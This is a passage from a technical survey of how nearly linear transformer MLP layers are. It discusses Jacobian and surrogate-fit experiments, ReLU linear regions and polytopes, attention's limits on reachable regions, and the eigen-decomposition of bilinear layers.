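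Li's experiment therefore supports the claim that a transformer block responds almost linearly to the removal of one feature. It also shows that a Jacobian between active features misses much of what happens to the features. But correcting the selection did not improve predictions of the model's behaviour. On a test of subject-verb agreement, Li inserted the predicted coefficients into the model and compared the effect on its output with the true effect. The mean error was 0.285 with the new selection, 0.146 with the old one, and 0.237 when predicting no effect. Li found that a change in the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct largely cancels the jumps in the coefficients, and the inserted prediction left this change out.

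### Changing several features at once

Testing features one at a time cannot establish that a function is linear. The product $pq$ is exactly linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so it would pass every such test. The gated neuron that detects "keep … in" is an example, since removing both words lowers its activation no further than removing either one.

Li tested combinations by setting several features to zero together. For the SAEs Li trained, the median error with reselection rose from 0.050 for one feature to 0.287 for two and 0.458 for sixteen. In the public pair for Pythia-70M, removing all 16 active features gave an error of 0.670, slightly worse than keeping the original selection. Averaging the derivative over several points along the change lowered the error to at most 0.0043 for Li's SAEs and 0.124 for the public pair. The block is therefore smooth enough to follow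 with derivatives, but its slope changes too much along the way to rely on the starting slope alone.

*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) examines how a model's output probabilities respond to changes in MLP neuron activations. The relationship was close to linear for small shifts in one neuron, and less linear for larger shifts or when several neurons were shifted at once. It was closer to linear in larger models, which the paper attributes to each neuron having less influence.

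Derivatives can also underestimate the effect of a large change. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) studies activation plateaus, regions around typical activations where small perturbations have little effect on later layers. The effect grows once a perturbation is large enough to leave the plateau, and how large it must be depends on its direction. Plateaus involve the downstream layers as well as any single MLP, so an MLP could respond linearly to a change that has a highly nonlinear effect on the final output.

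Farnik and colleagues studied one MLP at a time, in GELU models with at most 410 million parameters. They expected the method to be easy to extend to gated layers, and the Jacobian is easy to write down. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since computed it for Gemma's gated MLPs to compare them with transcoders. But the near-linearity might not hold for gated layers. If a feature with coefficient $s$ contributes $s g_1$ to a neuron's gate reading and $s u_1$ to its linear reading, their product contains the term $s^2 g_1 u_1$. A gated neuron can therefore respond quadratically to a single feature even where its gate function is linear.

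### One linear map for a whole dataset

The best-known claim of dataset-wide linearity comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They collected the residual stream before and after each transformer layer and found the matrix that best mapped one to the other. Their linearity score is

$$1 - \min_A \|\tilde X A - \tilde Y\|^2,$$

where $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the two sets of vectors, centered and scaled so that their squared entries sum to one. A perfect linear fit scores 1. They reported scores close to 0.99 for models including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM.

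The residual stream explains much of this high linearity score. Suppose a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream and perpendicular to it. A linear approximation that ignores the vector has an error of 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, so even a layer that added only noise of this size would score about 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that layer outputs were small compared with the stream, and that linearity decreased significantly when they subtracted the stream.

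Fitting a linear map to the MLP's own output avoids this problem. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) did this for BERT, a 2018 language model, using almost 900,000 tokens. Depending on the layer, the best linear map left 30% to 60% of the output's variance unexplained.

A linear surrogate can work when each neuron's pre-activation usually stays in a range where the activation function is nearly straight. We can then replace $\sigma(z)$ with $az + b$ and merge the two weight matrices into one. *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (2025) uses this idea to make models faster, based on neuron pre-activations in models such as Falcon-7B. Fitting the whole layer at once is more flexible, because errors from different neurons can cancel.

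In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (March 2026) fitted whole MLP layers in six models with ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights, using 10,000 Wikipedia tokens per fit. Balogh then replaced one MLP with its linear fit, left the rest of the model unchanged, and measured the change in perplexity on other Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the log-perplexity used above to compare activation functions. A 1.6% rise means the correct token typically gets about 1.6% less probability.

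| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Perplexity increase | Most expensive layer | Perplexity increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 8 | 1.6% | 23 | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5 | 0.38% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 10 | 1.9% | 0 | 513.2% |

Layer numbers start at 0. The GPT-2 Medium row leaves out layer 0, and Balogh calls replacing that layer catastrophic. Balogh tested only five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models.

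Replacing the MLP with a linear surrogate does little harm to the model's performance in many layers, especially in GPT-2. This doesn't prove that those MLPs are nearly linear, because an MLP's output could be very nonlinear and still be unimportant to the rest of the model. Comparing the surrogate with deleting the MLP would help distinguish these explanations, but Balogh did not make that comparison.

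### When a token needs the nonlinearity

Balogh also measured how much replacing the original MLP with the surrogate increased the loss on each token. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was 0.003 and the 95th percentile was 0.45. The nonlinearity therefore made almost no difference on most tokens and a large difference on a few.

This suggests using the surrogate only where it does little harm. Balogh trained a routing gate, a logistic regression on the MLP's input that selects either the surrogate or the full MLP. In the GPT-2 models, the gate could send 25% to 56% of positions to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Larger gates were not consistently better.

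Given one position labelled as safe for the surrogate and one labelled as unsafe, the gate ranked them correctly only 54% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It works mainly because most of its mistakes do little harm. In 4 of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium, the gated model had slightly lower perplexity than the original. The largest improvement was 0.10%, and Balogh had chosen the best of four gate designs for each layer, so the improvement could be due to chance.

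Balogh could not predict from a token's identity whether it needs the nonlinearity. A regression on 13 properties of tokens, such as frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variance in $\delta$. Balogh listed 221 tokens whose average $\delta$ exceeded 0.05 in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that occurred often enough in other articles, only 47 stayed above 0.05, and 40 had a negative average. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.04, and with a collection of fiction it was −0.06.

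Balogh concludes that context determines where nonlinearity is needed, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against simple token lists. A token could enter the list with only ten occurrences, and a single $\delta$ of 0.5 among nine zeros is enough to reach an average of 0.05, so many tokens may have been listed by chance. Balogh also trained one gate on the token embedding alone and another on everything the context had added. The two gates scored almost the same in layer 1 (0.533 and 0.538) and layer 12 (0.568 and 0.575), and the context gate was clearly better only in the last layer (0.567 and 0.605). Both gates predicted poorly, so the results don't show what distinguishes the tokens that need the nonlinearity.

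Average perplexity can barely change even when a linear surrogate fails badly on rare text. Suppose a model needs an MLP's nonlinearity to recall facts that matter at one token in 10,000, and the surrogate lowers the probability of the correct token there from 90% to 0.9%. The average loss rises by $\ln(100)/10{,}000$, or about 0.00046, and perplexity by less than 0.05%. Razzhigaev and colleagues found signs of this pattern in OPT-1.3B, where the linear approximations of some layers had very large errors on a few tokens. They suggested that rare features at these tokens strongly influence the model's behaviour.

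### Replacing several layers

Replacing one MLP at a time leaves the other layers intact, and they may compensate for the error. Balogh's experiments suggest they do. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. If these increases simply compounded, replacing four of the layers would raise perplexity by at most about 10%, and replacing twelve by at most about 34%. The actual increases were 17.9% for layers 10 to 13 and 246% for layers 4 to 15.

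Fine-tuning the rest of the model recovers much of the lost performance. Balogh replaced MLPs one by one, starting in the middle of the network, and trained the other layers briefly after each replacement. Perplexity was the same as in the original model with five MLPs replaced, but 72% higher with twelve.

Balogh then replaced only layers 10 to 13 and fine-tuned on 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Perplexity fell 10.2% below that of the original model, and Balogh describes the nonlinear MLPs in these layers as "actively harmful". The control experiments do not support this description:

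| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Four linear MLPs, fine-tuned | −10.2% |
| Four linear MLPs, fine-tuned for longer | −13.5% |
| Original MLPs, fine-tuned | −14.8% |
| Four MLPs with a learned mix of linear and nonlinear paths | −17.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model more than fine-tuning with linear MLPs, even when the linear version trained for longer. Most of the gain seems to come from adapting the model to Wikipedia. On a collection of fiction, the linearized model's perplexity rose by 38.6%. The mixed version beat ordinary fine-tuning, but it kept the nonlinear MLPs, with about 36% of the weight on average, and the linear maps gave it additional capacity, so its success supports combining the two paths rather than removing the nonlinear one.

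A smaller experiment in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Whipp replaced one early MLP in GPT-2 small with a linear map and fine-tuned only that map, which lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 64.3 to 57.3. Fine-tuning the original MLP in the same way lowered it to 43.6.

### Explained variance and SwiGLU models

Balogh tested only GELU models. Whipp included a SwiGLU model, llama-160m, along with GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. All three have 12 layers and a residual stream of width 768. For each MLP, Whipp computed the best linear map exactly and measured its $R^2$, the share of the output's variance it explains on new tokens.

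The results varied widely within each model. In GPT-2 small, $R^2$ was 0.996 in layer 2 but only 0.22 in layer 8. In llama-160m, it was high in layers 0, 3 and 11, with a maximum of 0.98, and between 0.37 and 0.59 in the other layers. Most layers of Pythia-160M were above 0.7. Llama-160m, the SwiGLU model, therefore lay between the two GELU models, and the product in its neurons did not make it unusually nonlinear by this measure.

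Solving for the linear map exactly matters because a few directions in a transformer's activations have far more variance than the rest, which makes gradient training slow. In one GPT-2 layer, a linear map trained for 3,000 steps reached an $R^2$ of only 0.25, while the exact solution reached 0.95. Stopping at 3,000 steps would have made the layer look much more nonlinear than it is.

A high $R^2$ did not reliably mean that Whipp could replace the MLP cheaply:

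| Layer | $R^2$ | Median $R^2$ of single output entries | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 52 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 76 |

The increases are in perplexity, from a starting value of about 64 for GPT-2 and 41 for llama-160m. The surrogate for layer 0 of llama-160m explained 96% of the variance but nearly tripled the model's perplexity, so the missing 4% evidently contained something that later layers depended on.

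Whipp suggests that the residual stream is sensitive to small errors in early layers. Later layers may amplify these errors. In the SwiGLU model examined in *Chaos in reason* (2026), the MLPs enlarge an average perturbation in all but the first few layers. But in GPT-2 small, a worse fit in layer 0 did little harm.

$R^2$ can also be high because of a single direction, since it gives more weight to the entries of the output vector that vary most. In layer 2 of GPT-2 small, a rank-one map achieved at least 90% of the total $R^2$ of 0.996. The median $R^2$ for individual entries was only 0.16. A circuit analysis that used the linear approximation would describe the dominant direction very well and most of the rest of the layer's output poorly.

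Whipp repeated the fits on *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles and found mostly the same layers to be linear. For each model, the $R^2$ values correlated at 0.95 or higher with those from Wikipedia. Whipp fitted new maps for each text, so this result shows that a layer's degree of linearity is stable, but not that one map works for all three kinds of text.

Since GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same size and activation function but different profiles, Whipp concludes that linearity is learned rather than architectural. The comparison rules out the activation function as the sole cause, but the models also arrange their layers differently. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, while GPT-2's MLP receives the attention layer's output. Balogh thinks this difference explains why GPT-2's MLPs are easier to replace. Testing the two explanations would require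 training models that differ only in this arrangement, or only in their training data or random starting weights.

Whipp fitted linear maps to two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, a larger SwiGLU model, and found an $R^2$ of only 0.04 to 0.07. Replacing either layer with its linear fit raised perplexity by 2.9 to 5.1 from 19.8. The median $R^2$ for single output entries was negative (−0.02 in one layer and −0.21 in the other), which is worse than always predicting the average. A linear map with a constant could do that, so the fits had not generalised well to new tokens, and their low $R^2$ does not show that the layers are almost entirely nonlinear.

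Too little data could be the cause. The linear fit for TinyLlama has 2,048 weights per output entry, and Whipp's experiments generally used 15,000 to 30,000 tokens per layer, a fifth of them held out for testing. The smallest of these samples leaves 12,000 tokens for fitting, and with that many, least squares would typically get a test $R^2$ of about −0.2 on an output that had no linear relation to the input. A larger sample might give a noticeably higher $R^2$. The same concern applies to Balogh's surrogates for Pythia-2.8B, which had 2,560 weights per output entry and used only 10,000 tokens.

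In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev and Ali (2025) replaced whole transformer blocks in several large language models with a linear map estimated from a small dataset, without retraining. With up to 25% of the model removed, it kept about 90% of its performance on standard benchmarks. This is useful for making a model smaller, but explaining a model also requires knowing which answers make up the missing 10%, because a circuit built on the linear map would be wrong in those cases.

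## Linear regions and polytopes in ReLU networks

A layer of ReLU neurons divides its input space into regions, and within each region the layer's output is exactly a matrix times the input plus a constant. These linear regions have flat sides, so researchers also call them polytopes. A single linear map approximates many MLPs poorly across a whole dataset, but within a region, path expansion can handle the layer exactly, using the same matrix and constant for every input. How much this helps depends on how many inputs share a region and whether people can interpret the regions.

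### Three neurons in a plane

A ReLU neuron switches on or off where its pre-activation $z = w\cdot x + b$ is zero. That boundary is a hyperplane: a line if the input has two dimensions, a plane if it has three. Take a layer with two inputs and three neurons:

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Output vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| 2 | $x_2$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| 3 | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | $(2, -1)$ |

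Neuron 3 has the same input weights and constant as the earlier neuron that detected "keep … in". Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the readings for the two words.

The three boundary lines cut the plane into seven regions. Three neurons have eight on-off patterns, but no input activates neuron 3 alone, because two numbers that are both zero or less cannot add up to more than 1.

In the triangle where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positive and add up to less than 1, only neurons 1 and 2 are active. On the other side of the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, all three are. The layer computes

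$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}x \quad\text{in the triangle, and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}3&2\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}x + \begin{pmatrix}-2\\1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{across the line.}$$

The two matrices differ by

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is neuron 3's output vector times its input weights, a matrix of rank one. On the line itself both formulas agree. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, each gives (0.5, 0.5). Further away they diverge: at (1, 1) the triangle's formula would give (1, 1), while the correct output is (3, 0).

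The same holds for ReLU layers of any size. The matrix for a region is the sum of the rank-one matrices of its active neurons, so if $k$ neurons are active in only one of two regions, the matrices for those regions differ by a matrix of rank at most $k$. A region's matrix is both the Jacobian and the frozen-gate map at every input inside the region.

In a deeper network, a later neuron takes the outputs of earlier ones as input, so its boundary bends wherever it crosses one of theirs. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, illustrate this with a network whose first layer has three neurons, which make seven regions. The boundary of a fourth neuron, in the second layer, is a closed ring that splits six of those regions, for a total of 13. Neighbouring regions still differ only in whether a single neuron is active. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost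 all weights, regions have at most $2d$ neighbours on average, where $d$ is the input dimension, however many neurons or layers the network has. In networks trained on synthetic data and three benchmark datasets, regions that contained data tended to have more neighbours than empty ones.

### Counting the regions

A new hyperplane adds one region for each piece into which the existing hyperplanes cut it. Those pieces are themselves the regions of an arrangement with one dimension fewer. The maximum number of regions $R(n,d)$ for $n$ neurons and $d$ input dimensions therefore satisfies $R(n,d) = R(n-1,d) + R(n-1,d-1)$, and the solution is

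$$R(n,d) = \sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n}{k}.$$

For three neurons with two-dimensional input, the maximum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. A layer reaches the maximum unless its hyperplanes have a special arrangement, such as being parallel.

A layer the size of those in GPT-2 small, with 3,072 neurons and 768 input dimensions, can have up to about $4 \times 10^{748}$ regions. The tokens in a training set of $10^{14}$ could fall into at most $10^{14}$ of them. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, expect each token to fall almost surely into a different region. A region's matrix is exact for every input in the region, but if they are right, in practice it describes only one token, much like a frozen-gate map.

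The number of regions depends on the input dimension as well as the number of neurons. With two inputs instead of 768, the same 3,072 neurons would make at most 4.7 million regions, which a computer could list. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an algorithm that can feasibly find every polytope in networks with thousands of neurons, and notes that most modern networks have about ten times as many neurons. A single layer of GPT-2 small has few enough neurons to fall in that range, but $10^{748}$ regions are too many to list.

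### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) proposed describing networks in terms of polytopes instead of neurons or directions. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and researchers often study directions because so many single neurons are polysemantic. But the meaning of a direction can depend on scale. In a fully linear network, doubling a hidden vector doubles everything computed from it and leaves the predicted class unchanged. In the image classifier InceptionV1, scaling a hidden vector switches some later neurons on or off, which changes the directions in later layers. When the vector for a picture of a cougar was scaled up, the network classified it as a cheetah. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within some range, which the direction alone does not determine.

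Inside a polytope the network is affine, so this problem does not arise. Black and colleagues give each polytope a spline code, a string of ones and zeros that marks which neurons are active. In the example above, the triangle has code 110 and its neighbour across the line has 111. The number of places where two codes differ is their Hamming distance. Polytopes a short Hamming distance apart should usually have similar maps, so a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps.

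This led to the prediction that each small region of activation space has one meaning, even where a direction has several. Black and colleagues clustered hidden vectors from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 models, and most clusters had a recognisable theme, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the spline codes also worked, although a code records only which neurons are on. One cluster from GPT-2 small contained decimal points and another contained spans of time.

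These clusters are weak evidence for polytopes in particular. Nearby vectors tend to have similar meanings in any reasonably smooth network, wherever its polytope boundaries lie, and clustering the hidden vectors did not use those boundaries. Black and colleagues also used a standard factorization method to extract 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 small, and most of them also seemed to have a single meaning.

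They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between inputs with different meanings. They measured density by dividing the Hamming distance between two spline codes by the ordinary distance between the two hidden vectors. In InceptionV1, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output. The untrained network did not show this difference.

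The proposal also implied that polytopes determine the range over which a direction keeps its meaning. If so, the predicted class should change where a growing vector crosses many boundaries. But the boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and the origin, and became sparser as the vector grew. The class often changed far from the origin, where there were few boundaries, so boundary density did not locate the changes of meaning that had motivated the proposal.

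The argument from scale also applies less directly to current language models. Balestriero and colleagues point out that many of these models' MLPs have no biases. Without biases, every hyperplane passes through the origin and every region is a cone. Multiplying a layer's input by a positive number therefore never moves it into another region, though changing one component's contribution relative to the others still can.

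Black and colleagues were not sure that the gains outweighed the drawbacks. The approach replaces directions that mean the same thing everywhere with directions that are valid only locally. Clustering also assigns each input to exactly one group, while a word in a sentence usually has several features at once. It is unclear how to break a cluster down into features to study separately.

### Regions with almost the same map

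When an input crosses a boundary, one neuron switches on, and its activation starts from zero. One crossing among thousands of neurons therefore changes the output very little. Changing the model's prediction takes many crossings, or a few important ones.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word. For each pair, they moved the residual stream after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's in small steps, and ran the rest of the model at each step. With "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in", the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then barely changed again. With "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed steadily.

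Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. In Qwen2-0.5B, moving between two unrelated prompts typically crossed one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of gate values in the last MLP changed sign. The number of sign changes is a lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed, because it covers only one of 24 layers and compares only the start and end of the path. Qwen2 uses SwiGLU neurons, so a sign change marks a boundary only approximately. The jumps between stable regions were sharper in larger models and after more training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

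Most polytope boundaries therefore have little effect on the output by themselves, so a complete list would contain mostly irrelevant detail. Grouping polytopes, as Black and colleagues suggested, is more promising. But Janiak and colleagues find stable regions by observing the output, which does not identify the neurons responsible for a sudden change in it.

### How attention limits the reachable regions

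An MLP can have more linear regions than its inputs can reach, because attention restricts what the MLP receives. A head's output is a weighted average of transformed vectors, so a head that attends to three positions can only produce points in the triangle with those three vectors as corners. With more positions, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape, and adding the heads' outputs combines their shapes.

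Balestriero and colleagues use this to show that the dimension of an attention layer's output is at most the number of positions with nonzero attention weight, summed over all heads. They then show that the number of regions the output can reach grows exponentially with this dimension. For example, 12 heads that attend to 10 positions each give at most 120 dimensions, and a 120-dimensional slice through the space of a 3,072-neuron layer can cross about $10^{219}$ regions. With 20 positions per head, the limits are 240 dimensions and about $10^{364}$ regions.

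These are upper limits on the number of regions available and do not measure how many the model uses. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so strictly speaking every earlier position counts, but Balestriero and colleagues count only positions whose weight is above a tenth of the head's largest.

To test whether a higher dimension goes with better reasoning, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 models mathematics questions preceded by up to ten worked examples and counted the attention weights above 0.1. When the examples raised this count in the last layer, the models answered correctly more often. Random tokens in place of the examples also raised the count in the first layer, but this increase was not associated with better answers. More regions are evidently not enough to improve reasoning, and the last-layer result is only a correlation.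 A relevant example could attract attention and also help the model for reasons unrelated to the number of regions.

The position of a text within the regions carries information about the text. Balestriero and colleagues computed seven numbers per layer, or 224 per text for Llama 2 7B, based on the share of neurons with positive gate readings and the distance from each token to the nearest boundary. A linear classifier trained on these numbers ranked a toxic text above a harmless one 99.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the best existing detector they tested. They had assembled the dataset themselves and trained their classifier on part of it, which probably gave it an advantage. On a public benchmark with a fixed test set, a classifier based on the same numbers scored 99.88%, against 98.85% for the best entry in the original competition. These results show that activation patterns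 differ between kinds of text, but not how the model uses the patterns. Averaging over tokens and neurons also removes most of what a circuit analysis would need.

### Smooth and gated neurons

With the smooth activation functions of most current language models, an MLP layer is not exactly affine on any region of typical inputs.

Balestriero and colleagues nevertheless describe their region formula as exact for the MLPs in Llama 2 and Mistral. They reason that a sigmoid-gated unit is a ReLU that is in each of its regions with some probability. This is true in a sense for an ungated SiLU neuron. At $z = 1$ the multiplier is 0.73, so the output is 0.73 times what an active neuron would give plus 0.27 times the zero an inactive neuron would give. But these weights change with the input, so the weighted average of the two affine maps is not itself affine.

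Even with a hard ReLU gate, the SwiGLU layers in Llama 2 and Mistral would be piecewise quadratic, so their regions would have exact boundaries but the map inside each region would not be affine.

In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) instead replace each smooth activation function with a small ReLU network that approximates it. They rely on a general theorem that such a network exists for any desired accuracy on a given dataset. The substitute has exact linear regions, but their boundaries don't exist in the original model and depend on which substitute a researcher picks. Halving the length of the straight pieces used to approximate a GELU divides the error by about four and doubles the number of boundaries per neuron, so a better approximation has more and smaller regions.

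### Attention between tokens

Theorems about linear regions usually concern networks with a single input vector, while a transformer mixes several. Ma and Wolfinger prove that, ignoring normalization layers, a transformer with ReLU MLPs is piecewise linear when its input is one token. With only one token, every head gives it a weight of exactly 1, so attention reduces to a fixed matrix. With two or more tokens, the attention weights come from a softmax of products of the inputs, and the model is no longer piecewise linear.

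The proposed solution separates the two sources of change. Between attention steps, a token's vector passes through the piecewise linear network of the single-token theorem. Attention to other tokens then adds a displacement that may push the vector into a different region. This split is valid, but the theorem covers only the part without context. The theory takes the displacements as given, although they contain everything the model takes from the rest of the prompt.

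The last step of the model has exact regions in any case. The model's top prediction is the token with the largest score $W_j\cdot z + b_j$, where $z$ is the final vector and $W_j$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Since

$$\|z\|^2 - (W_j\cdot z + b_j) = \big\|z - \tfrac12W_j\big\|^2 - \big(b_j + \tfrac14\|W_j\|^2\big),$$

the winning token is also the one with the smallest adjusted distance to $z$, measured from the point $\tfrac12W_j$. Cells defined this way make up a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, with one polytope per token. Ma and Wolfinger label every earlier region with the cell that its vectors would eventually reach without context.

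The Geometric Lens finds the label of a vector from a middle layer by running the remaining layers with every head attending only to the vector's own position, then taking the top prediction. The test prompts describe a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names and then ask for the city where the Louvre is. In a set of such prompts about Paris, Phi-2 never gave the right answer. At layer 20, the Geometric Lens gave it 56% of the time, compared with 5% for applying the unembedding matrix directly and 55% for Patchscopes, a method that inserts the vector into another prompt. In similar prompts about Berlin, the figures were 49%, 0% and 13%.

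This is evidence that the correct city is present partway through the model. But the method runs the model's own smooth MLPs and never computes a linear region or its matrix, so its success does not depend on the polytope account being right.

Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026) include attention between tokens in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*. They prove that transformers can approximate maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several linear functions, and that the number of linear regions transformers can approximate this way grows exponentially with depth. In their construction, the attention layers compute the maxima and the MLPs only apply affine maps. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't describe the regions of a trained model.

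### Smooth fitting or discrete decisions

A layer's many small linear regions might together approximate a smooth curve, in which case no single boundary matters much. Or the boundaries might act as switches that send different kinds of tokens through different computations. Balogh (2026) argues for switches in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, based mainly on evidence from the last layer of GPT-2 small.

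Balogh subtracted the best linear fit from each MLP's output, then tried to predict the remainder with polynomials of degree 2 to 7. On the tokens with the largest remainders, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Clustering the tokens and fitting a separate polynomial to each cluster did not help.

This is weak evidence against a smooth function. The polynomials had 50 input variables and were fitted on about 7,000 tokens. A full quadratic has 1,326 coefficients per output, a full cubic has 23,426, and a full polynomial of degree seven has over 264 million. The higher-degree fits must therefore have either had far more coefficients than tokens or left out most products of different variables. A function can also be smooth without being close to a low-degree polynomial.

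The positive evidence concerns eight neurons in layer 11, which Balogh selected because their firing rates differed most between tokens with small and large remainders. A neuron counts as firing if its activation exceeds 0.1. Seven of the neurons usually fire when a linear map would do, and neuron 2123 usually fires when it would not:

| Of the seven neurons, number firing | Tokens on which neuron 2123 fires | Average size of MLP output | Perplexity increase without the MLP |
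|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

The trend is strong, and a network with random weights does not show it. None of 1,000 random sets of neurons with broadly similar firing rates showed as strong a trend for the eighth neuron. However, that comparison favours the real set, because Balogh picked its neurons for their relation to the remainder.

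Balogh also describes neuron 2123 as 93% to 98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven, and calls this "a hard IF/ELSE". The percentage is the share of tokens on which only one neuron of a pair fires, out of those on which at least one does. It is high for almost any pairing of a rare neuron with a common one. For one of the pairs it is 95.7%, but it would be 89% even if the two neurons fired independently. The seven neurons overlap with neuron 2123 less than they would if they fired independently, but each still fires on about 15% to 40% of the tokens that activate it, whereas an if/else switch would have no overlap.

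From the on-off patterns of eight neurons, a classifier predicted whether a token was among the quarter with the largest remainders with 79.2% accuracy, slightly more than the 78.8% it reached from the neurons' exact activations. This is only limited evidence that the patterns contain the relevant information, because always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time. The exact activations were clearly better at predicting the size of the MLP's output, with an $R^2$ of 0.36, compared with 0.22 for the patterns.

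Removing neuron 2123 changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so the neuron does not control the supposed switch. Balogh agrees and calls it diagnostic rather than causal. Three of the model's middle layers have no comparable structure. The pattern also did not appear in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but Balogh examined neurons with the same index numbers, which have no relation to those in the small model. A fair test would search each model for its own set of neurons and then check whether switching the whole set changes which computation the layer performs.

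## Bilinear layers and polynomial approximations

The matrix for a linear region stops being valid once an input crosses the region's boundary. A bilinear MLP has no such boundaries, and one formula describes it for every input. It is a gated linear unit without the gate's activation function, so each neuron just multiplies two linear readings of the residual stream:

$$a = (w\cdot x)(v\cdot x).$$

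A bilinear layer is still nonlinear, but its product of sums can be multiplied out, unlike the GELU of a sum. This lets path expansion continue through the MLP, although the number of terms grows extremely fast with depth.

### One tensor for every input

Let neuron $n$ have input weights $w_n$ and $v_n$ and output vector $p_n$. Multiplying out its two readings gives entry $k$ of the layer's output as

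$$y_k = \sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad B_{kij} = \sum_n p_{n,k}\,w_{n,i}\,v_{n,j}.$$

$B$ is a third-order tensor, an array with three indices. The entry $B_{kij}$ is the coefficient of the product of input entries $i$ and $j$ in output entry $k$. $B$ depends only on the weights, so unlike a frozen-gate map, it doesn't have to be recomputed for each input.

For a residual stream of width 768, the tensor has 453 million entries, while a layer with 2,048 neurons has only 4.7 million weights. Researchers can avoid building the whole tensor by looking at one output direction $r$ at a time, such as the unembedding vector of a token. The output along $r$ is

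$$r\cdot y = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \sum_n (r\cdot p_n)\,\tfrac12\big(w_n v_n^\top + v_n w_n^\top\big).$$

Since $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same number, only the sum of their two coefficients matters. Giving each of them half of that sum makes $Q$ symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$, directions that the matrix only stretches or flips, and real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the factors by which it does so. In terms of these,

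$$r\cdot y = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2.$$

The contributions of 2,048 neurons to one output direction thus reduce to at most 768 squares with no cross terms. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the others, the corresponding squares may be enough to approximate the output. GELU neurons can't be regrouped this way, because the activation function acts on each neuron's pre-activation separately.

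Appending a constant entry of 1 to the input brings biases into the same framework. A neuron that computes $(w\cdot x + b)(v\cdot x + c)$ has a product term, two linear terms and a constant, and one tensor can then represent all of them.

### The eigenvectors of a single neuron

For one neuron with an output weight of 1, $Q$ is $\tfrac12(wv^\top + vw^\top)$. Let $\hat w$ and $\hat v$ be $w$ and $v$ scaled to length one. Multiplying out shows that

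$$Q(\hat w \pm \hat v) = \tfrac12\big(w\cdot v \pm |w||v|\big)(\hat w \pm \hat v).$$

So two of the eigenvectors are the sum and difference of the unit vectors along $w$ and $v$, with eigenvalues $\tfrac12(w\cdot v \pm |w||v|)$, and all other eigenvalues are zero. Unless $w$ and $v$ are parallel, one of these eigenvalues is positive and the other negative. The two eigenvectors are also the preferred directions of a strongly active gated neuron, but here they describe the neuron exactly.

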